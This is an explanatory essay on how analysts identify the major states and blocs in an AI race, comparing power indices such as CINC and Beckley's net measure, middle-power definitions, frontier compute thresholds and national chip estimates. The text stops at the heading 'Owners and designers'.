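# How analysts decide which states and blocs are major actors in an AI race

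## What a list of major actors is for

An AI race is a competition between states or blocs to get more capable artificial intelligence (AI), or more advantage from it, before their rivals do. A major actor is a state or bloc whose choices can change the race's course or outcome. A bloc here is any group of states that an analyst treats as one unit, whether or not they have common institutions. Analysts, governments and treaty drafters all make lists of major actors. Nearly all these lists begin with the United States and China, but they differ after those two.

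*The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, names the European Union (EU), the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers, and mentions neither Taiwan nor Russia. A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, picks Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, and counts the EU alongside two of its members, France and Germany. All three lists omit Russia, although Justin Haner and Denise Garcia placed it among the five leaders in autonomous weapons in 2019. Results can be unstable even with a single method. India rose from seventh to third within a year in Stanford University's index of national AI activity, according to *India Ranks Third Globally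 in Most Vibrant AI Hub* in Outlook Business.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author wanted the list for. Schwab and colleagues were comparing laws, so they needed places that write rules for AI built elsewhere. They also wanted every region represented and could only cover languages their researchers read. Kenya qualifies because it is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, but this isn't evidence that it could build a leading system. The Forethought post is about which liberal democracies the United States needs in order to beat China, so the United Arab Emirates falls outside its scope.

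The double entry for Europe has a different cause. The EU's 27 member states have transferred some of their powers to common institutions, and how much the Union can decide varies by field. It sets tariffs for all its members, shares the regulation of products with them, and leaves them in control of their armies. Its AI Act of 2024 follows the same division. The law covers AI on the European market but, as Schwab and colleagues note, excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. Analysts therefore have good reason to list the EU when they study regulation and France when they study armies.

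### Three meanings of "AI race"

In the most ordinary sense, an AI race is an economic and technological competition in which firms and governments try to build better AI, sell more of it, and put it to work in factories, hospitals and offices sooner than others do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "standard" technological race of this kind, which countries run for the usual strategic and economic reasons. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, split the American–Chinese contest into five races, including one to spread AI through the economy and another to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. They quote David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defining victory as 80 percent of the world using American technology. By that definition, a country with no AI developer of its own still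 matters as a customer.

Competition in military AI is narrower, with states seeking an advantage in weapons, intelligence and command. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, traces talk of an "AI arms race" through a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned against autonomous weapons. Both critics and supporters of military AI have used the phrase since. Knowing who has the best general-purpose model is of limited help in identifying the leaders in military AI. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is home to a leading AI developer, but, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, both use drones in their war that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

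The third meaning is a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the usual route. Developers first reach artificial general intelligence, which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. These systems then help design their successors, which are better still at designing AI, so progress speeds up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, which would make second place worth very little.

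Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. They argue that returns to research usually diminish, that the need for chips and electricity would slow the leader, and that knowledge leaks. Their best example is o1, the first "reasoning" model from the American company OpenAI, which appeared in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. This shows that a rival can follow quickly at the present pace of research, but it is weaker evidence about a much faster pace. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of ordinary progress, and the main dispute is whether that is enough to dominate a rival.

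Politicians seldom say which AI race they mean. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Readers of any list of major actors therefore have to work out which race is meant, because a race for customers has dozens of serious participants and a race to superintelligence may have two.

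### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. A model consists of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, specialised chips run vast quantities of text, code and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. Engineers design this process but do not write the resulting behaviour by hand. Once the model is in service, chips must do further work to produce each answer, which the industry calls inference. A developer therefore needs chips, electricity, data, skilled people, and the money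 to pay for them.

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Some laws use this measure to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. A developer running 100,000 of them at 40 percent of that peak would reach the Californian threshold in about a month.

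Such thresholds are easy to apply but can miss capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a twenty-fifth of the Californian threshold, although R1 was close to the best models of its day. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would therefore prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Schwab and colleagues use the Californian threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada do not qualify because the estimated training compute of their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, is below it.

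Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains a model. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

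Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, one of the frontier developers, had compute equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Over the same period, the electrical power behind that compute rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Few governments could match that sum for a single project, which explains much of why so few countries host a frontier developer.

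The United States and China lead the AI race. The leading American firms are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms, of which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are among the best known. In late November 2026 the strongest public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months. A month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had found a gap of only 3 percent on a different benchmark, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported. New American models and a change in the index explain some of the difference,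 and the two countries lead on either measure. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, but coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues regard them as arguably an early stage of the feedback described above.

### Leading, delaying and consenting

Even after an analyst has chosen which race to study, the list of major actors depends on whether it is meant to show who could lead, who could stop or delay a leader, or whose consent an agreement would need.

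The list of possible leaders is the shortest, at least for frontier models. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power, meaning a state with influence but below these two superpowers, can match either of them on its own. Segal treats private laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right, observing that the ability to develop new models and the best knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly with them. This could be a reason to list companies instead of states, but an episode in June 2026 suggests that the state can still overrule them. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access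 to Mythos, its most advanced model, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later relented.

More states can delay a leader than can become one. Some hold a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can hold up everyone else. In 2023 Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *AI and Geopolitics*, thought that AI had no chokepoints comparable to those in nuclear technology, because data and computing power were widely available. Events since then have gone against that view. Zhipu AI delayed its planned releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. According to the same report, DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so control of a chokepoint may delay a determined rival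 without stopping it. Winter-Levy considers such positions valuable to middle powers in almost every future, and cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a successful bet. States can also use force to delay a leader. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a superpower that expects to lose permanently attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can. A state may have the weapons for such an attack even if it is well behind in AI.

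A list of major actors can also identify whose consent an agreement needs, though drafters disagree about who belongs on it. Scher and colleagues give the initial seats on their governing council to the United States and China, and would add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They reason that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did, so a longer halt needs more countries to take part. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes a treaty that would begin without any superpower. It would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population, and they would then use trade restrictions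 and sanctions to press other countries to join. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would be almost indispensable to such a coalition, whatever the quality of its AI models. The paper acknowledges that the plan could fail if it came too late, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept even complete economic isolation.

Russia's rank depends heavily on what the list is for. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By 2026, Russia is not a candidate to lead in frontier models. It ranks much higher in military AI because it has tested autonomous drones in a long war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also describes a "learning community" in which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange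 battlefield lessons and develop systems together. Russia ranks higher still as a possible spoiler because it has a large nuclear arsenal. Arbel and Tokson note that many parts of that arsenal have no network connection and would be hard to disable by cyberattack.

Whether Russia's consent is needed depends on the agreement. Russia has roughly 2 percent of the world's people and a similar share of world output at market exchange rates, so the middle-power treaty could take effect without it and lose almost nothing. A Russian refusal would be a bigger problem for the plan of Scher and colleagues, which calls for members to disrupt a holdout's AI development if sanctions fail. Few governments would want to try that against a nuclear power.

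## Great powers, superpowers and middle powers

Writers on AI have borrowed the terms "great power", "superpower" and "middle power" from political science. They have also inherited an old disagreement about whether a state's rank comes from what it has or from how other states treat it.

### Capabilities and recognition

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave the best-known list of capabilities in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He held that a state's rank depends on the size of its population and territory, its natural resources, its economy, its military strength, and its political stability and competence, all taken together, so excelling at one does not make a state a great power. Waltz did not weight the items and thought that common sense could usually settle which states belonged in the top rank. Taiwan would not qualify, however important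 its chip factories are, because it has a small territory and only about 23 million people.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, agreed in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that a great power needs front-rank military strength, but he added a social condition. Other states must recognise it as having special rights and duties, such as a say in questions of peace and security for the whole international system, and its own leaders and people must see it that way too. Bull therefore did not count Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany as great powers, despite their military strength. Wikipedia's *Great power* describes inclusion in conferences as a practical sign of recognition. Before the United Nations existed, several great powers would meet to settle major political questions, and a state's inclusion depended on its standing.

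The Correlates of War Project, an American research programme that has collected data on wars since the 1960s, keeps a list of major powers with the dates each joined and left. The current members are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Germany and Japan dropped out in 1945 and returned in 1991, and India has never been on the list. The compilers relied on agreement among scholars and set no numerical threshold. The list also affects which countries count as states, because the project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) requires a country outside the United Nations to have more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from two major powers.

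### CINC and how it works

The same project publishes the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each component, the compilers add up the figures of all states in a given year and divide each state's figure by the total. This gives the state's share of the world, and CINC is the average of the six shares:

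CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6, where each s is the state's share of the world total for one of the six indicators.

A state with nothing would score 0 and a state with everything would score 1. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the example of a state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent. These add up to 18.6 percent and average 3.1 percent, so the state's CINC is 0.031, which is higher than five of its six shares. One large figure can raise the average considerably, even if that figure is wrong. A typing error once gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000, when it had about one million. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the correction cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

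The compilers wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do today, so they included steel but not semiconductors. They also left out natural resources and good political institutions, which are both on Waltz's list. They thought that the other indicators already reflected natural resources to a considerable extent, and that good political institutions affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities but are not capabilities themselves. They did not design CINC to predict who wins wars.

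### Beckley's objection

CINC has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s. Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such gross totals overstate the power of poor, populous countries. A state has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can spend on competing with rivals, and a gross total leaves out those costs.

A hypothetical country with 15 percent of the world's people, 12 percent of its city dwellers, 10 percent of its soldiers, 5 percent of its energy use, 4 percent of its steel and 2 percent of its military spending has a CINC of 0.08. A richer country has 4 percent of military spending, 3 percent of energy use, 2 percent of steel and 1 percent each of people, city dwellers and soldiers. It scores only 0.02, although it spends twice as much on its armed forces.

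Ideally an analyst would subtract the costs one by one. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's book, describes his idea of a balance sheet of each country's assets and liabilities. Complete accounts do not exist for most countries in most years, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a substitute. If two economies are the same size, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. At 2024 market exchange rates, China's economy is about two thirds the size of the American one, but its score is only about a tenth of the American score.

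Beckley found that his measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures do. Reardon (2019), in *Article Review 122*, calls the move from gross to net resources an important contribution. But the net measure also produces odd results. On the same 2024 figures, Germany scores slightly higher than China, which few people would accept as a description of world politics. Adjusting GDP for differences in prices raises China to about 40 percent of the American score and leaves Germany below 20 percent, so the results depend heavily on a choice of exchange rate that has nothing to do with the theory.

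Critics have also questioned whether a low income per head is always a handicap. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, replying to an earlier version of Beckley's argument, points out that low incomes can make it cheaper to develop, build and field military forces. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that debates over whether China has caught up with the United States use the wrong benchmark. Past great powers often competed hard against the leading state with only a quarter or a third of its GDP. The Soviet Union kept up the Cold War for decades, though its GDP was at most about 44 percent of America's.

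Lind's point applies well to frontier AI, which depends on a few very large projects. OpenAI has committed $50 billion to compute for 2026, which equals about 0.25 percent of China's yearly output but around 5 percent of Switzerland's, even though the Swiss are several times richer per person. For such a project, the size of the whole economy matters more than Beckley's index would suggest. His argument is stronger when assessing how long a country can sustain many such projects at once.

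### From superpowers to AI superpowers

The word "superpower" dates from the 1940s, and William T. R. Fox applied it in a 1944 book to the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Hans Morgenthau later limited it to the first two because they had the strongest capabilities in the world and were far ahead of the next state. Lind uses the same two conditions. She takes the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, checks which measures of power fit that list, and works out what level a rising state had to reach. China reaches that level and exceeds the Soviet Union at its height on most measures. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the necessary armed forces. India and Russia are close to the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending. Lind concludes that only the United States and China are great powers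 today, which excludes five of the seven states on the Correlates of War list.

In writing on AI, a superpower is a state able to compete for the lead by itself, which today usually means the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls these two the "AI superpowers". Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, prefers the term "great AI powers" and distinguishes them by compute, talent and the capacity of the state. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) supports the grouping with an index by the Center for a New American Security, in which all fifty top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, come from the two countries.

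The case for counting China as an AI superpower is weaker when measured by private investment. Chatham House puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. China's total was about a twelfth of the American one and only about twice that of Britain, a middle power, so on this measure China fails Morgenthau's test of a wide gap to the next in rank. However, private investment excludes Chinese state spending, and Chinese developers have produced models near the frontier with comparatively little money. China's place among the AI superpowers rests mainly on those models. This fits Lind's view that a challenger needs enough to compete but does not need parity.

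### What makes a middle power

"Middle power" has never had an agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues note that political scientists have variously defined it by material and military capability, regional influence, behaviour in international organisations and how a state's diplomats describe their country. The definitions all describe a state that ranks below the superpowers but still has some influence through its market, technology, arms or diplomacy.

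The use of the term "middle powers" in AI owes much to Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* defines the group as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". This could mean either the most advanced economies or most of the advanced economies. Schwab and colleagues use the first reading, which gives a shorter list. Kenya is excluded under either reading, and India is doubtful because its economy is large but its average income is low.

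Leicht's advice to these countries has varied, and so have the features that make them important. In the *Roadmap* (January 2025), he urged them to find a bottleneck, a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) see adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies as the best chance for middle powers. In the June 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he wanted them to band together and build their own frontier models. There he also speaks more broadly of countries "that don't build their own frontier AI models" and no longer includes wealth in the description.

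Chatham House and Brookings also assume that middle powers will depend on others for the leading models. Chatham House recommends that a middle power specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. It considers energy perhaps the strongest source of leverage, which favours the Gulf states, where fuel is cheap, and cool countries such as Canada and Finland. Brookings sees the most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI. Suppliers of the leading models can attach conditions, and *Sovereign by necessity* gives the United Arab Emirates as an example of a state that accepted such terms in a partnership with the United States.

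### The sample of Schwab and colleagues

Schwab and colleagues based a test on this dependence. A jurisdiction is an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how others deploy models. It hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. The test uses this Californian threshold because a government without such a company cannot regulate a model during training, when its capabilities are set, and must deal with firms it can neither license nor tax.

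The sample consists of twenty of the middle powers: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Fourteen of them belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body under the OECD.

Kenya and Nigeria are included because wealth is not part of the definition. The draft laws of Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are the only ones outside the EU that would legally require providers to evaluate models, assess systemic risks and report incidents. None of the four had become law by the end of July 2026. Schwab and colleagues explain that they use "jurisdiction" in a functional sense, which implies nothing about political or diplomatic status, so they can include Taiwan. Taiwan enacts and enforces its own AI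 rules, and its semiconductor industry has the highest market value of any in the sample. The functional sense also lets them list the EU alongside France and Germany, since all three make rules, although adding up the entries would count some of Europe twice.

Schwab and colleagues name France and Canada, the homes of Mistral AI and Cohere, as their boundary cases. Training Mistral's Large 3 took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Mistral released the model in December 2025 and said it had trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, 3,000 H200s would need more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

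A larger model from Mistral would not necessarily end France's status as a middle power. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading developer. If only a tenth of its weights were active at a time, as in many recent models, it would need about 170 trillion. France therefore remains a middle power unless Mistral's later training runs have been much longer or have used many more chips. About 32,000 H200 chips could reach the threshold in three months, so one large data centre could be enough to move France out of the group.

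Where the threshold is set also matters. Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If Schwab and colleagues had used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ instead of California's, France would have counted as the host of a frontier developer in 2024.

Britain is arguably a harder case than France or Canada. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, still has its headquarters in London. Britain counts as a middle power only if one treats the American parent company as the developer, which is reasonable because Google in California controls the money and the chips. But the British government has more direct access to the people who build a frontier model than one would expect in a country classed as having no frontier developer.

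### Scores for nineteen jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues also scored every jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, to show that the sample covers a wide range. Each score is the unweighted average of six marks, each out of ten, for economic weight, defence, resources and compute, diplomacy, domestic AI governance, and participation in international AI governance. Scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

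| Jurisdiction | Overall | Resources and compute | Diplomacy | International AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8.15 | 5.42 | 9.87 | 9.24 |
| United Kingdom | 8.08 | 4.78 | 9.92 | 9.29 |
| Japan | 7.73 | 6.48 | 6.45 | 8.69 |
| South Korea | 7.36 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 8.71 |
| Taiwan | 5.07 | 6.49 | excluded | 0.00 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.74 | 3.91 | 6.27 | 1.07 |
| Kenya | 3.42 | 0.56 | 4.25 | 4.82 |

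Most of the points are based on rank. A country ranked *r* among *N* receives 10 × (*N* − *r*) ÷ (*N* − 1) points, so the first gets 10 and the last gets 0. Schwab and colleagues instead score the number of notable AI models on a logarithmic scale, where 663 models earn 10 points and 26 earn 5. This keeps the largest producers from dwarfing everyone else, but it also makes a country with a small industry look much closer to them than it is.

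France ranks first overall because of its diplomacy score, although it is only fifth for resources and compute, behind Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the diplomacy score depends on membership of the UN Security Council, where a permanent seat earns 10 points, a recent temporary seat 3 and no seat 0. The ranking thus applies Bull's idea of recognition to AI powers, and it raises France and Britain because the victors of the Second World War gave them permanent seats in 1945.

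Recognition has the opposite effect on Taiwan. The sources for economic weight and diplomacy publish no separate figures for it, so Schwab and colleagues average its other four marks, much as CINC averages only the components for which a state has data. They keep Taiwan's zero for international AI governance because they regard exclusion from governance meetings as a real limit on its standing. Dropping the zero would raise Taiwan's average from 5.07 to 6.76 and its rank from thirteenth to sixth. Both treatments are defensible, because the zero is relevant to who can speak at a summit but not to who can interrupt the supply of chips.

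### A threshold or a graded rank

An advantage of the 10²⁶ test is that a state's other strengths cannot make up for failing it. A Security Council seat, for example, does not help a government inspect a training run. Schwab and colleagues found that the states' shared lack of a frontier developer explained the laws in the sample better than their scores did. France and Germany, which rank first and fifth overall, have no national AI statute that imposes duties on general-purpose AI, while Brazil, which ranks twelfth, has three binding instruments in force.

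The test does not distinguish among countries below the line. France has a company that trains large models and Kenya does not, yet the test puts both in the same category. If several middle powers built a frontier model together, as Leicht proposes, the test would reclassify only the country where the developer had its headquarters. Compute is also an imperfect sign of ability. A country whose best developer had made DeepSeek's R1 would have counted as a middle power in January 2025, despite having one of the strongest models in the world.

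A graded score preserves these differences but doesn't show where one class of states ends and the next begins. Among the nineteen, no state scores more than 0.55 points above the next, so any line between middle and minor powers would be arbitrary. Lind avoids this problem by basing her thresholds on states that historians already accept as great powers. AI has no comparable record, since hardly any country has yet entered or left the top rank.

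South Korea's rules for AI models suggest a partial remedy. They also use a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but a model must also meet tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are. If analysts applied a similar rule to countries, a large but mediocre training run would not be enough for a developer to qualify as frontier. The rule would still miss R1. To include models like R1, analysts would have to accept near-frontier performance as an alternative to high compute, which would require a reliable way to compare models.

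## Compute: where the chips are, who owns them and who makes them

A training threshold depends on the computation behind a single model. Analysts who want to compare whole countries more often count chips.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for watching compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked which inputs to AI a government could regulate, and thought that compute had four useful properties. First, outsiders can detect it, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one user is running it, nobody else can. Third, anyone with a list of the chips can work out their total capacity. Fourth, very few firms make them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and do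 not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. They contrast chips with algorithms, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once published, and give the example of RSA encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

The argument was about regulation, but it carries over fairly well to lists of major actors. If outsiders can find and count chips, they can estimate what each country has, and if only a few firms make chips, they can identify who could cut a country off. Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised systems, including military ones, need little compute, so a country with few chips may still be dangerous. Chips are also hard to count. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private clusters or show how fully their owners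 use them. They list the facilities they could document and do not treat these as national totals.

### One chip, several countries

Even a perfect count of chips would not settle which country each one belongs to. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which is headquartered in Singapore, runs the two largest sites there with links to Chinese tenants. It earns 69 percent of its revenue from one firm with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An Nvidia chip in such a building counts for Malaysia by territory, for Singapore by the owner of the data centre, for the United States by designer and for Taiwan by manufacturer. None of these measures counts the chip for China,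 although a Chinese company may be using it.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three of these layers: the AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. The researchers studied nine leading cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity and together have about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, or groups of large connected data centres, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the infrastructure for training. Most states therefore score zero even on territory, the most generous of the three measures. The count doesn't weight regions by size, though, and it leaves out clusters that companies build for themselves.

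Control over manufacturing is a fourth layer. Its map is the most unusual, because some of the countries on it have very little compute of their own.

### Chips by territory

Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip, and a cluster is a group of chips that work together as one machine. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the best scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares. The figures come from a dataset of individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China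 discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Customs records provide a check because they do not depend on companies announcing what they have built. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises estimates, updated in November 2026, that combine these records with data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is close to the earlier one. The Chinese share is lower, but the two methods count different things, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

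Customs records can show signs of chip smuggling even when smugglers falsify their declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

An analyst needs a world total to turn shares into quantities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate relies on chip companies' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and Stanford HAI warns that it shows trends better than exact numbers. The total is probably too low, because the series adds 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that some sales were still missing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put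 sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Applying the customs shares to 20 million gives about 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a higher figure of 2.8 million for China in April 2026. One author added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or used remotely in other countries. Another estimated the total from what China's models would need for training and use, and got almost the same number. ChinaTalk thought at the time that more than a third of the total was remote. Excluding that share would leave China with at most about 1.9 million, very near the customs estimate. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within a factor of ten.

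Counting data centres is much easier than measuring their computing capacity, but it gives a misleading ranking. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, yet few people would conclude that Germany has more AI compute than China. Stanford HAI points out that such counts ignore size and computing capacity.

### A ranking that counted plans

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data centre operator TRG Datacenters, ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, followed by Saudi Arabia and South Korea. China came seventh, behind India. The Emirates' total is larger than Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025.

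TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's dataset of clusters, which includes planned sites and labels them as such. Adding up the largest planned sites in the dataset gives nearly the same totals as the ranking:

| Country | TRG Datacenters' total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Largest planned sites in Epoch AI's data (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
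| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The match leaves little doubt that the company counted planned machines as working ones. South Korea's fourth place depends on a single 3-gigawatt data centre that its backers hoped to finish in 2028. About half of the American total comes from a campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering, which Epoch AI's dataset marks as unlikely.

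TRG Datacenters also seems to have counted some plans twice. One Emirati entry is a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI very roughly estimated at 20 million H100-equivalents based on its stated power and 2030 completion date. Another entry is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the same campus with 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

The error lowered China's ranking most. TRG Datacenters gave it 400,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of ChinaTalk's later estimate, because Chinese companies publish little about what they have and even less about what they intend to build. The ranking compared other countries' plans for 2030 with what outsiders could verify in China in 2025. The Federal Reserve used the same dataset more carefully, charting existing and planned clusters separately and leaving China out of the chart of planned clusters because it lacked information.

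### Owners and designers

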